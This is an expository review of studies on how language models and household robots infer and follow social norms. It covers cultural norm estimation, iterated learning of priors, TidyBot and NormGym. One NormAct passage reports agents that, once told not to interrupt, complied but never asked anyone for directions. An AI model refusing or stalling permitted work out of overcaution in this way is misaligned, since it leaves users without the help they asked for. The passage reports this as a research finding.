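Models may be good at averages because of how they learn. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) assumes that training combines many writers' contributions into something like the average contributor, so that a model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it. If this is right, a small group's customs will have a low prior probability even when the training text describes them.

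### Judging people who refuse to help

Different models start from quite different norms on some questions. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 prompts about a person who either helps or refuses to help another, for example with money or food. Each prompt included the reputation of the person in need, good or bad, and the model had to decide which of the two reputations the potential helper deserved.

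When the person in need had a good reputation, every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. The models disagreed about people with bad reputations. Theorists of cooperation have names for the four possible rules:

| Rule | Helping a person of bad repute | Refusing to help a person of bad repute |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
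| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |

Most models approved of helping and fell between image scoring and simple standing, depending on how often they excused a refusal. Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. Models from the same company could differ a lot, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. In most families, newer and larger models excused refusals more often. If a care home upgraded its robot's model, the robot might therefore become more tolerant of staff who won't swap shifts with an unreliable colleague.

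Pires and colleagues simulated a whole population adopting each rule. When everyone held the same opinion of each person, people cooperated in about 96% of interactions under stern judging and 24% under shunning. When people formed their own opinions of one another, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's version of stern judging fell almost to zero.

However, the rule a model appears to follow depends partly on the prompt. Nearly all the models changed their judgements somewhat with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names, and more with the kind of help requested. When Pires and colleagues told four of the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. The study has no human ratings for these stories, so it does not measure whether the models' judgements match anyone's norms.

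### Drawing out a prior with iterated learning

A model that disapproves of refusing in 70% of such stories does not necessarily assign a 70% probability to a norm against refusing. Iterated learning, a method that psychologists developed for people, comes closer to measuring the prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2025) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

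In their illustration, the researcher asks the model how long a 20-year-old man will live, and it predicts 65. The researcher then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and asks about a man of that age. The model now predicts 78, so the researcher picks the next age between 1 and 78, and so on. After enough rounds, the predictions no longer depend on the starting age and are samples from the model's prior over lifespans.

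To see why, let $h$ be the model's guess and $d$ the data it sees. Each round draws data from $p(d\mid h)$, and the model then draws a new guess $h'$ from $p(h'\mid d)$. If the guesses already follow the prior $p(h)$, the new guesses will follow it too:

$$\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h')$$

The process therefore settles on the prior.

In one experiment, GPT-4 estimated from ten coin flips how often the coin would land heads. The next ten flips came from a simulated coin with that estimated bias, and the process repeated. The starting coins landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, but after twelve rounds most of the estimates were close to 0% or 100%. People's estimates of proportions drift in a similar way. GPT-4 behaved as if most coins were lopsided, though if asked directly it would presumably answer that most coins are fair.

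The method assumes that the model draws its guesses as Bayes' rule requires, and many models do not. Zhu and Griffiths tested this assumption in a task about how strongly a protein affects a gene. They predicted GPT-4's answers to further questions using either the recovered prior or a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. The recovered prior's predictions correlated better with the answers when the protein suppressed the gene (0.79 against 0.72), but only slightly better when it activated the gene (0.86 against 0.85).

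None of their tasks involved norms. A version for the care home might show the model a log of one evening in the common room, ask which rule the residents follow, generate a new log from the model's answer, and repeat. Generating the logs would require assumptions about how people behave under each rule, such as those that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built into their learner. The results could show which rules a model expects in a care home before it has any evidence from one.

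### Whose norms models know best

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) extended the prediction task to 90 societies. The benchmark was a survey in which 25,422 people rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations. Four models estimated the average rating of each scenario in each society.

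Within a typical society, the models still did well. The table gives the correlation between a model's estimates and a society's survey averages across the 150 scenarios, averaged over the societies in each region. The West here includes all of Europe.

| Model | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
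| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

But a model could score well here just by knowing what people nearly everywhere think. To test whether the models knew how societies differ, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the models' estimates with the survey results across societies for each scenario. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers.

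The models' estimates also varied only 0.43 to 0.49 times as much between societies as the real values did. Understating the differences can reduce error. If estimates correlate at 0.3 with the truth, squared error is lowest when they vary 0.3 times as much as the truth. Because the models' estimates were such a weak guide to which societies were stricter, they arguably still varied too much.

Their knowledge was also uneven across behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers discuss cultural differences more explicitly when the behaviour is vulgar. A country's customs about where to read a newspaper may hardly appear in text. A robot used in a new country may therefore be much better at predicting whether kissing will offend people there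 than whether chatting will.

The models' advantage over individuals also shrank outside the United States. On average across the 90 societies, GPT-5's estimates were closer to a society's average rating than the ratings of 55% of its respondents. This share ranged from 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 82%.

All four models made smaller errors for more developed countries; error and development correlated at −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this relationship disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. So the models may do worse in less developed countries because the norms there are further from the general norm, and not simply because less text describes them. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues,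 2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East.

Asking in the local language helped a little. In 16 societies, it raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and made the estimated differences larger, but some of the extra variation did not match the real differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models could recover the differences between the two countries' answers when asked in either English or Arabic.

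When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, the United States came second to Australia. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. An agent that doesn't know where it is may therefore start from a model's estimate of American norms, which differs somewhat from the norms Americans have. Tests such as NormAd supply more local detail step by step.

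The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. The sampling probably does not explain the weak results, because the students' averages were almost the same as those of all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models how norms had changed over twenty years, and compared their answers with an earlier survey of 26 of the societies. When they excluded scenarios about headphones, which have become much more common, the correlation between estimated and measured change was about zero for three models and 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wynn and colleagues worry about norms that shift after a model's training text is complete, but these models had trouble even with earlier shifts.

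### Acting on a norm that nobody has stated

Survey questions are explicitly about norms, but a deployed agent usually has to recognize that a norm is relevant without being told. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes covering eleven everyday tasks. The agent received a picture of the scene and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road, and chose its actions. It could reach the goal either by following a familiar norm, such as using the crossing, or by breaking it. The instructions did not mention the norm.

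The agents reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the prompt added a general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, and to 63.8% when it stated the specific rule. The effect of the general reminder suggests that the models already knew some of the norms they had broken. For example, the reminder did not state the rule of giving way to another person, but compliance with that rule rose from 38% to 90%.

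Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help. Five general norms, retrieved from a database of more than 150,000 entries, raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant parts of the scene raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that the model's main difficulty was noticing what mattered in the scene, rather than a lack of general knowledge about norms. This is plausible, but nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant, and some descriptions came close to giving the answer away. For example, the description of a friend's bedroom included an instruction to consider whether to go in.

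Part of the difficulty may come from interpreting images. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models 30 short stories about familiar norms, such as knocking and queueing, as text and then as comic strips. The models answered questions about the norms more accurately from the text.

The lowest scores in *NormAct* may also be due simply to agents stopping once they have done what the user asked. Without a reminder, no agent washed its dishes after eating or put the mop back after cleaning. Both duties arise only after the requested task is done, so an agent that stops there will fail even if it knows that people are supposed to wash up.

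Stating the rule could also make agents too cautious. In one task, the agent needed directions, but some of the people nearby were talking to each other. Telling the agent not to interrupt them raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7% but lowered joint success from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the rule stated, the agent complied but never asked anyone for directions.

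## Experiments on learning familiar norms from few examples

A model that knows many general norms still has to find out which ones a particular group follows. Several experiments gave a learner a few examples of a familiar kind of rule and measured how quickly it began to behave like the group. The learners were mostly fast. But a language model has probably read about rules like these many times, so it is hard to say how much it learned from the examples.

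### Watching a group divide money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Social Contract AI*, used this game to test whether GPT-4 could learn a group's norm by observation. Each player in the group was a language model with a fixed instruction such as "be selfish when making offers". Selfish players kept almost everything, and altruistic players gave almost everything away.

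The assistant consisted of two copies of the model. One read the record of a round of games and wrote a short principle to follow. The other played by that principle without seeing the record. Each round had eight games between members of the group and two between a member and the assistant. The first copy then revised the principle before the next round. Each run had five rounds, and the researchers did 20 runs of each condition.

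The assistant's offers started near an even split, partly because GPT-4 tends to be fair unless told otherwise. When everyone in the group followed the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single revision, so about ten games were enough to override that default. The assistant learned more slowly when only two games in each round involved a member of the group, which suggests that it was using the evidence.

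However, the task was easy. The prompt told the model that the players followed some principle, and encouraged it to push its own principle to the extreme. Selfish, fair and altruistic play are the standard policies in a game that economists have discussed since at least the middle of the twentieth century. GPT-4 only had to identify which of these policies the players followed, and one offer of nothing would almost be enough to do that. It is also unclear whether the policies were norms or just shared habits, because Fränken and colleagues did not report how often players punished an offer by rejecting it.

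In mixed groups, the assistant's choices followed the proportions in the group. When 80% of the policies were selfish and 20% altruistic, it became selfish in about 80% of runs and altruistic in the rest. An ideal learner looking for one shared norm would side with the majority much more often. For example, if each game favours one policy by four to one, six games played selfishly and two played altruistically give odds of 256 to 1 that the shared norm is selfish. In a care home where a fifth of the staff ignored a rule, a robot that learned like this assistant might ignore it about one time in five.

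The researchers then asked an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars to divide grams of medicine, and its offers became much more altruistic. The assistant had returned to its prior when the situation no longer resembled its examples. The researchers had chosen that altruistic prior arbitrarily, so the shift did not reflect GPT-4's own default.

Whether this was a mistake is debatable. "Be selfish" and "be selfish with money" predict the same behaviour in every game played for dollars, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Someone who has watched colleagues haggle over a lunch bill knows little about how they would share painkillers. When the researchers asked for reasons in a separate run, the assistant offered 22 of 33 litres of baby formula and explained that infants need it. But its offers changed in a similar way when it had learned with amounts below 1,000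 and then had to divide billions, which is harder to defend.

In the last condition, the altruistic players were rude. One gave away all 16 dollars and added, "You better be grateful for this generous offer, you ungrateful swine!" The assistant still moved towards the group's offers, but more slowly, and it had not fully matched them after five rounds. It adapted similarly slowly when selfish players flattered their partners.

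The offers were as informative as before, so the model apparently treated tone as evidence too. Generous people in its training text are probably seldom abusive, which would make an insult evidence against altruism. Pretraining therefore seems to affect how a learner weighs each observation, as well as its prior. A robot might need more examples to learn the norms of a kind but brusque team.

### How one correction spreads to related actions

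Prior knowledge also includes a sense of which actions are alike. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot that receives a penalty for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that other thefts are wrong too, without having to commit each one and be corrected.

The learner predicts the rating of an untried action from the ratings of actions it has tried, giving more weight to similar ones, so its predictions depend on how it measures similarity. For example, the experiment includes refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride and refusing to buy a winter jacket because it has no hood. A learner that compares wording might group the two refusals, so a penalty for the first would make it avoid the second. People would more likely group refusing to pay the driver with stealing a quarter from a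 shopkeeper, and a learner that did the same would avoid the theft after being corrected about the taxi.

In the mathematical version, $y$ is the list of ratings so far, $K$ holds the similarities among the tried actions, and $K^*$ holds the similarities between tried and new actions. The predicted ratings are

$$\hat{y}=K^{*\top}K^{-1}y$$

With two tried actions and one new one that is equally similar to both, this becomes

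$$\hat{y}=\frac{c^*\,(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2+c}$$

where $c^*$ is the similarity of the new action to each tried one, $c$ is the similarity of the tried actions to each other, and $\sigma^2$ is the similarity of an action to itself.

Suppose people rated both tried actions 40 points below neutral, with $\sigma^2=1$, $c=0.5$ and $c^*=0.6$. The learner predicts that the new action is 32 points below neutral. If it wrongly takes $c^*$ to be 0.2, it predicts only 11 points below, an error of 21 points, and may well try the action. If it makes an equally large mistake about $c$, taking it to be 0.1, it predicts 44 points below, an error of 12 points. In general, misjudging how a new action relates to the tried ones causes a larger prediction error than misjudging how the tried ones relate to each other.

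The researchers first checked the theory in more than 2,300 simulated runs. They gave learners accurate similarities and then corrupted them by varying amounts. The accurate similarities were calculated from the moral scores that the learners were trying to discover, so they practically contained the answer. Learners with more accurate similarities learned faster (correlations of −0.61 to −0.74 between accuracy and the number of steps needed, depending on the type of learner) and made fewer immoral choices (−0.70 to −0.80). Beyond a certain level of corruption, learners did worse than one that used no similarities.

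The experiment with human judgements is more informative. It used 50 actions, which people had rated from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, such as fairness and honesty. Other people had rated how similar the actions were, with more than 20 judgements per pair. The learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, picking from ten at a time and receiving a reward based on the average human rating. It then made 1,000 choices among the other 25 without further learning.

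As a control, some learners used similarities based only on the length of each action's description. The table gives the number of choices with a morality rating below 50.

| Source of the similarities | Immoral choices while learning | Immoral choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 38 | 18 |
| Length of the description | 594 | 438 |

The researchers also took similarities from 20 language models. These correlated only weakly with human judgements, from 0.06 for the worst model to 0.40 for GPT-4. When a model's similarities were more human-like, the learner's choices among new actions were more moral (a correlation of 0.63) and fewer of them were immoral (−0.69). As the derivation predicts, the morality of these choices correlated more strongly with how well the model matched human judgements on pairs of one tried and one new action (0.77) than on pairs of tried actions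 (0.50).

More human-like similarities helped with new actions for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it. The results on harm during learning were less clear. Learners with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices for morality and three other qualities. According to Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, the extra bad choices were only just below the cutoff, and severely bad choices became rarer.

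The similarities and the ratings both came from English speakers in the United States, so the norms grouped actions in ways the similarities already captured. A local norm may group actions differently. When the reward was the length of the description, the learner that used human similarities averaged 70 points while learning, compared with 80 for the learner that compared lengths.

### Why moderate disagreement might be worst

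In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) predict a U-shaped relation between how closely a learner's view of the world resembles its teacher's and how well it learns from few examples. Very similar and very dissimilar learners should need few examples, while those in between should need many.

In their model, a teacher describes something new by answering questions such as "is it more like b than like c?" The student interprets each answer using its own similarities. If the two disagree on a fraction $\epsilon$ of comparisons, the answers are like messages over a noisy line, and each one carries

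$$C(\epsilon)=1+\epsilon\log_2\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of usable information. The minimum number of answers grows in proportion to $1/C$. Compared with perfect agreement, disagreement on 10% of comparisons requires nearly twice as many answers, and disagreement on 30% more than eight times as many. At 50%, the answers carry no information. At 90%, the student needs only as many as at 10%, because it can reverse everything it hears.

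For norms, this would mean that a newcomer from a place where every rule was the opposite could learn quickly if they knew the rules were reversed. Experiments with flipped labels, described later, test whether language models can make this reversal.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 computer-vision models, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The models had to learn new image categories from 1 to 80 examples each. The models most similar to people did best, and the least similar did better than those in the middle. Similarity to humans explained about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example on image sets like the ones used to measure that similarity.

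This supports the theory only loosely. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at exactly 50% disagreement, but the statistical test put it at the average model's similarity to people. One family of models, BEiT, learned well despite very low similarity to people, but nothing suggests that it did so by reversing human judgements. The test also didn't involve language models or norms. The steady improvement in the experiment with 50 actions doesn't contradict the U, since correlations between 0.06 and 0.40 probably all lie on the side where more agreement helps.

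### Household rules from a few placements

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) provides a more practical test, using a robot that tidies up. A version of GPT-3 receives a few examples of where one person puts things, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarises these as the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applies the rule to new objects.

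The robot has to learn one person's preferences about where things go. Nobody enforces these preferences, but the inference is much the same as for a household norm. The researchers wrote 96 scenarios, each with two to five places to put things and two examples for each place. They then tested the model on new objects with different amounts of help, a useful comparison that many other experiments lack.

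| What the model received | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| No examples | 45.6% |
| Examples only | 78.5% |
| Examples, which it first summarised as rules | 91.2% |
| Rules that a person had written from the examples | 97.5% |

Random guessing would get roughly 30% right, so general knowledge of where things go added about 15 percentage points. Four to ten examples raised accuracy by up to another 46 points, which is good evidence that the model used them.

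Summarising the examples also seems to have made the model rely less on its prior and more on what this person did. In one illustration, the model was given the light-and-dark examples but had to place new clothes without first summarising the examples. It put black socks in the drawer and a white shirt in the closet, the same answers it gave with no examples at all. These are sensible places for socks and shirts in general.

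Better general knowledge did not guarantee better learning from examples. Google's PaLM 540B placed 49.6% of new objects correctly without examples, slightly more than GPT-3, but only 75.7% after summarising examples. Failed summaries most often just listed the objects in the examples, which gave no guidance on where to put new ones.

On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object that the overhead camera located, so the errors were in perceiving and handling objects.

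TidyBot's researchers wrote its rules themselves, however, and real households are less consistent. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in the same simulated space, such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. People's fridge arrangements varied more from one occasion to the next than those generated from TidyBot-style rules. For example, someone might move the peanut butter between shelves but prefer to have it near the bread. Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, which also uses a language model, records several acceptable places for an object and considers what is already on the shelves. It reproduced people's arrangements better than the earlier systems they tested, including TidyBot.

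An observed arrangement may also be wrong. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that earlier methods usually assume everything already in the room is where it belongs. Its system allows for misplaced objects and passes only uncertain decisions to a language model. Both complications make each example weaker evidence, so a robot in a real home should need more examples than TidyBot's results suggest.

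### Telling learning from recognition

When a norm is familiar, a model's behaviour doesn't show whether it learned the norm quickly or already knew it. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths had this problem when they let nine chat models choose among the 50 actions directly. Each prompt listed the actions tried so far and their ratings. Most models averaged less than one immoral choice, and the worst averaged 2.9. A model that already knew stealing was wrong would have done as well without seeing any ratings, so the low averages don't show that the models learned efficiently from the ratings. The researchers attribute the result to the models' earlier training.

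For an ideal Bayesian learner, recognising a norm differs from learning a new one only in degree, because the learner starts with a higher probability for a familiar norm and needs less evidence. The distinction matters in practice because a model that can only choose among rules it has seen before will fail in a workplace with an unfamiliar rule, and testing it on familiar norms won't detect this failure.

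The simplest control is to repeat the test without examples, as Wu and colleagues did. When a chat model chooses among actions, its first choice provides this baseline because it comes before any feedback. But improvement over the baseline doesn't prove that the model used the content of the examples, which may just have reminded it what kind of task it was doing. Giving it another household's examples would test this. If the model placed one family's clothes equally well after seeing where a different family kept theirs, it was not using the content of the examples.

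*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control a simulated household robot. In one part, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, with house rules such as serving elders before children. A model could follow these rules by reading them or by already knowing the custom, so the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes and tested seven models. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed ones. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used two hands to give something to an elder when the original rules required it, and one hand when the reversed rules did. In the remaining case, Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory.

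So these models were not simply acting out a custom they knew. But the robot's instructions stated the rules, so the experiment tested whether the models would follow stated rules. A test of inference would require the model to work out the reversed rule from examples, such as a log in which a grandmother objects when someone serves her before the children.

Tests with arbitrary norms rule out recall but cannot measure how much a prior helps. Researchers could measure this by keeping the evidence the same and varying how plausible the norm is. For example, they could show a model logs of three snack queues that differ only in whether people follow a very common, fairly common or very unusual rule. They could estimate the model's prior for each rule through iterated learning. If the priors were nine in ten, one in two and one in a thousand, and each example favoured the true rule by four to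 one, an ideal learner would need one, three and eight examples respectively to be 95% sure of the rule. A model whose counts rose in this way would be learning with the help of a prior. If it needed one example for the common rule but still got the unusual one wrong after fifty, its quick success with the common rule would be better described as recognition.

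## Experiments on learning arbitrary norms from sanctions

A newcomer that follows a norm with no evident purpose has probably learned it from the group. Li and colleagues built *NormGym* around such norms. The strongest models worked out many of them, but mostly by breaking them and being penalized, and they made little use of what happened to others.

### How NormGym works

The newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid seen from above. A planning program controls the five to nine other agents in the café. Every agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt, and at each step it can move one square or wait. The newcomer's task has two parts, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door.

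Each run has one hidden norm, drawn from a library of 50 in four families.

| Family | Norms | What they govern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may act | Nobody may sit down before visiting a marked zone |
| Coordination | 16 | Where agents stand in a queue | The queue zigzags away from the counter |
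| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

When an agent breaks the norm, everyone can see a red cross on it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation, as much as it earns for both parts of its task. One of the other agents doesn't know the norm either, so the newcomer may see another agent sanctioned.

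The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it writes down its best guess and how confident it is. It then uses its last guess in six tests, without being able to revise it. Three tests are in the same café, with new starting positions and goals, and three are in one of nine other layouts, such as a bank or a library. With 50 norms, each model takes 300 tests.

The shortest route in each test breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't achieve joint success (here, finishing both parts of its task with no violation) by luck. For instance, if nobody may use the bottom door, the newcomer first has to go to a seat at the bottom right, which makes that door the nearest exit. If only one agent at a time may enter a zone, another agent is already in it when the newcomer arrives.

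Learning should be easier here than in a real common room. The instructions state that a norm may apply, that a red cross marks a violation, and that the newcomer's goal is to infer the norm. Sanctions immediately follow violations and never target the wrong agent. Violations during the 200 learning steps also don't count against joint success, although they would presumably bother the residents of a real care home.

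### How well the models did

The table gives joint success as a percentage. The family columns and the first overall column are for the café, and the last column is for the other layouts.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, other layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
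| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Joint success fell only a little in unfamiliar layouts, so what the models had learned was mostly not tied to the café's floor plan.

Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, so in at least 36% of those tests it finished the whole task but broke the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86.3% of its goals when it had to infer the norm and 99.7% when it knew the norm. Wrong beliefs about the norm therefore seem to have kept GPT-5.6 Sol from finishing some tasks, as well as leading it to break the norm.

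The largest gap between inferring a norm and following it was in queueing. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the required queue in 91.7% of tests when it knew the shape, but in 20.8% when it had to infer it. Allocation was the hardest family for Opus 5 and for people, perhaps because seven of its eleven norms depend on shirt colour, so a learner has to remember who did what as well as where they did it.

Smaller differences between families are not very informative. Each model learned each norm only once and used the same belief in all its tests, so a family's score depends on 11 to 16 attempts at learning.

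Four small open models achieved joint success in 0% to 3.3% of café tests. These results are weak evidence about their ability to learn norms, because most of them could hardly do the task. Llama 3.2 11B reached 3.0% of its goals and GLM-4.6V-Flash reached 11.7%. Agents trained from scratch also did badly.

For the human figure of 88.0%, Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so each norm got about four attempts. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The typical participant may therefore have done no better than Opus 5. Li and colleagues present the figure only as a check that people can solve the tests.

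The tested models are no longer the newest. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic rated Claude Fable 5, another of its public models, as at least as capable overall. Anthropic has since introduced a successor on its *Claude Opus 5.5* page. Current models may well score higher, so the pattern of the tested models' errors is probably more useful than the exact percentages.

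### How beliefs changed during learning

To track what the models were learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score all 70,000 guesses from 1 (an unrelated rule) to 7 (the same rule in other words). Thirty people then reviewed a sample of the scores. They agreed with 70% and disagreed with 14%, though they had read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasons before answering.

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then almost stopped improving, well below the maximum score. These models were still getting evidence about the norm, because they kept breaking it and incurring penalties until the end.

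Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else's, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most people who took the same test said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this rule from step 40 to step 96, although other agents made 173 moves that broke it in that time and none drew a penalty. It revised the rule only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

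An ideal learner would have needed very few of those moves to reject the rule. Every violation draws a red cross, so one unpunished violation should refute the rule. A learner that expected to miss one cross in ten would still have treated each unpunished move as ten-to-one evidence against the rule. If it had started out 95% confident in the rule (odds of 19 to 1), it would have thought the rule probably false after two such moves.

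Some of the difference between learning from a model's own violations and learning from other agents' may come from how the test presents them. The model's written record shows when it committed a violation and keeps up to five of its older ones. The record also lists the other agents' positions, but which of them were sanctioned appears only in the picture, for one step. A model that reads pictures less reliably than text would learn more from its own violations for this reason alone. A fairer comparison would put every agent's violations in the written record.

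This doesn't explain the 173 moves as easily, because they came about three per step. The model kept getting new counterexamples and never had to remember an old one.

Compliance can be excellent evidence of a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used no sanctions, and their learner acquired its norms by noticing what the others passed up. The research agenda from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that an outsider can discover a group's unstated rules from the things people would want to do but reliably avoid. The newcomer in the café could learn from seeing somebody walk past the nearest exit to reach a farther one, but only by asking what that agent would have done if there were no norm.

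### Sanctions in ordinary conversation

An experiment with group chats had a somewhat more encouraging result. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) put a model into a chat with three or four characters played by another model. The characters follow a norm, but nobody tells the first model that one exists. In one chat, for example, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes and would find sympathy out of place. If the model breaks the norm, the characters react as people in a chat might, such as by objecting or mocking the model.

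After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down 84.3% of the time, for example by apologising or changing its tone. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 79.7% of the time, and four open models between 57.6% and 71.9%. Models backed down after 80.4% of direct objections and 61.4% of mocking imitations. However, an apology is weak evidence of learning, because a model can apologise without identifying the norm it broke.

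For Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more often the others had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it, the smaller the share of the model's later actions that broke it (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The open models showed no such relation. The correlations may reflect learning from others' compliance, which the *NormGym* models hardly managed, but the number of demonstrations depended partly on when the model first broke the norm. A model that finds a norm easy will tend to break it late, after seeing many demonstrations, and to break it less often afterwards, even if it learned nothing from them. An experiment that fixed the number of demonstrations in advance would show whether the demonstrations themselves reduce violations.

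The chat norms are also familiar customs, so a model may need only a few examples to recognise one. Jacniacki and Bilski's pairs of opposite norms show how much compliance depends on the models' habits. Across all six models, compliance averaged 99.3% when a group used informal address, such as first names, and 64.3% when it required formal address.

### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also tried to teach norm learning directly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and kept the other 17 for testing. They trained a separate version for each family of norms, so the test norms were closely related to the training norms. For example, a version trained on clockwise movement was later tested in a café where everyone had to go anticlockwise.

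The experiments compared four kinds of exercise. The model had to pick the norm from a list, choose a permitted move for itself, judge whether another agent's move broke the norm, or do a mixture of the last two. In each exercise, the model was given the history so far, and a program rewarded correct answers.

| Training exercise | Joint success with new norms | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
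| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing permitted moves | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging others' moves | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing and judging | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result, 13.7%, was 7 successes in 51 tests. The model did much better on the exercises themselves. After the mixed training, it judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time in exercises that also used new norms. The untrained model scored 53.4%, and guessing would give 50%.

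The training did not change how the model used evidence while exploring. Its stated beliefs still barely changed when it saw others comply or get sanctioned. It could say whether someone's move was a violation when asked, but it did not use that ability unprompted to work out the norm. Larger models might benefit more from the training, but Li and colleagues trained only this one, which initially could not complete most of the tasks.

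### What a learner can still expect

A newcomer can't guess the content of an arbitrary norm, but it can have useful expectations about the form. For example, anybody who knows cafés expects people to queue at the counter. In the queueing norms, only the shape of the queue was arbitrary, so a model could get part of the norm right by assuming that it should join at the back.

Expectations of this kind can greatly reduce the evidence a learner needs. An ideal learner that knew the list of 50 norms and considered them equally likely would need only five observations, each four times as likely under the true norm as under any other, to be 95% sure. The models did not have this list, so they had to generate candidate norms themselves, using whatever they had learned in pretraining about the kinds of rules groups have.

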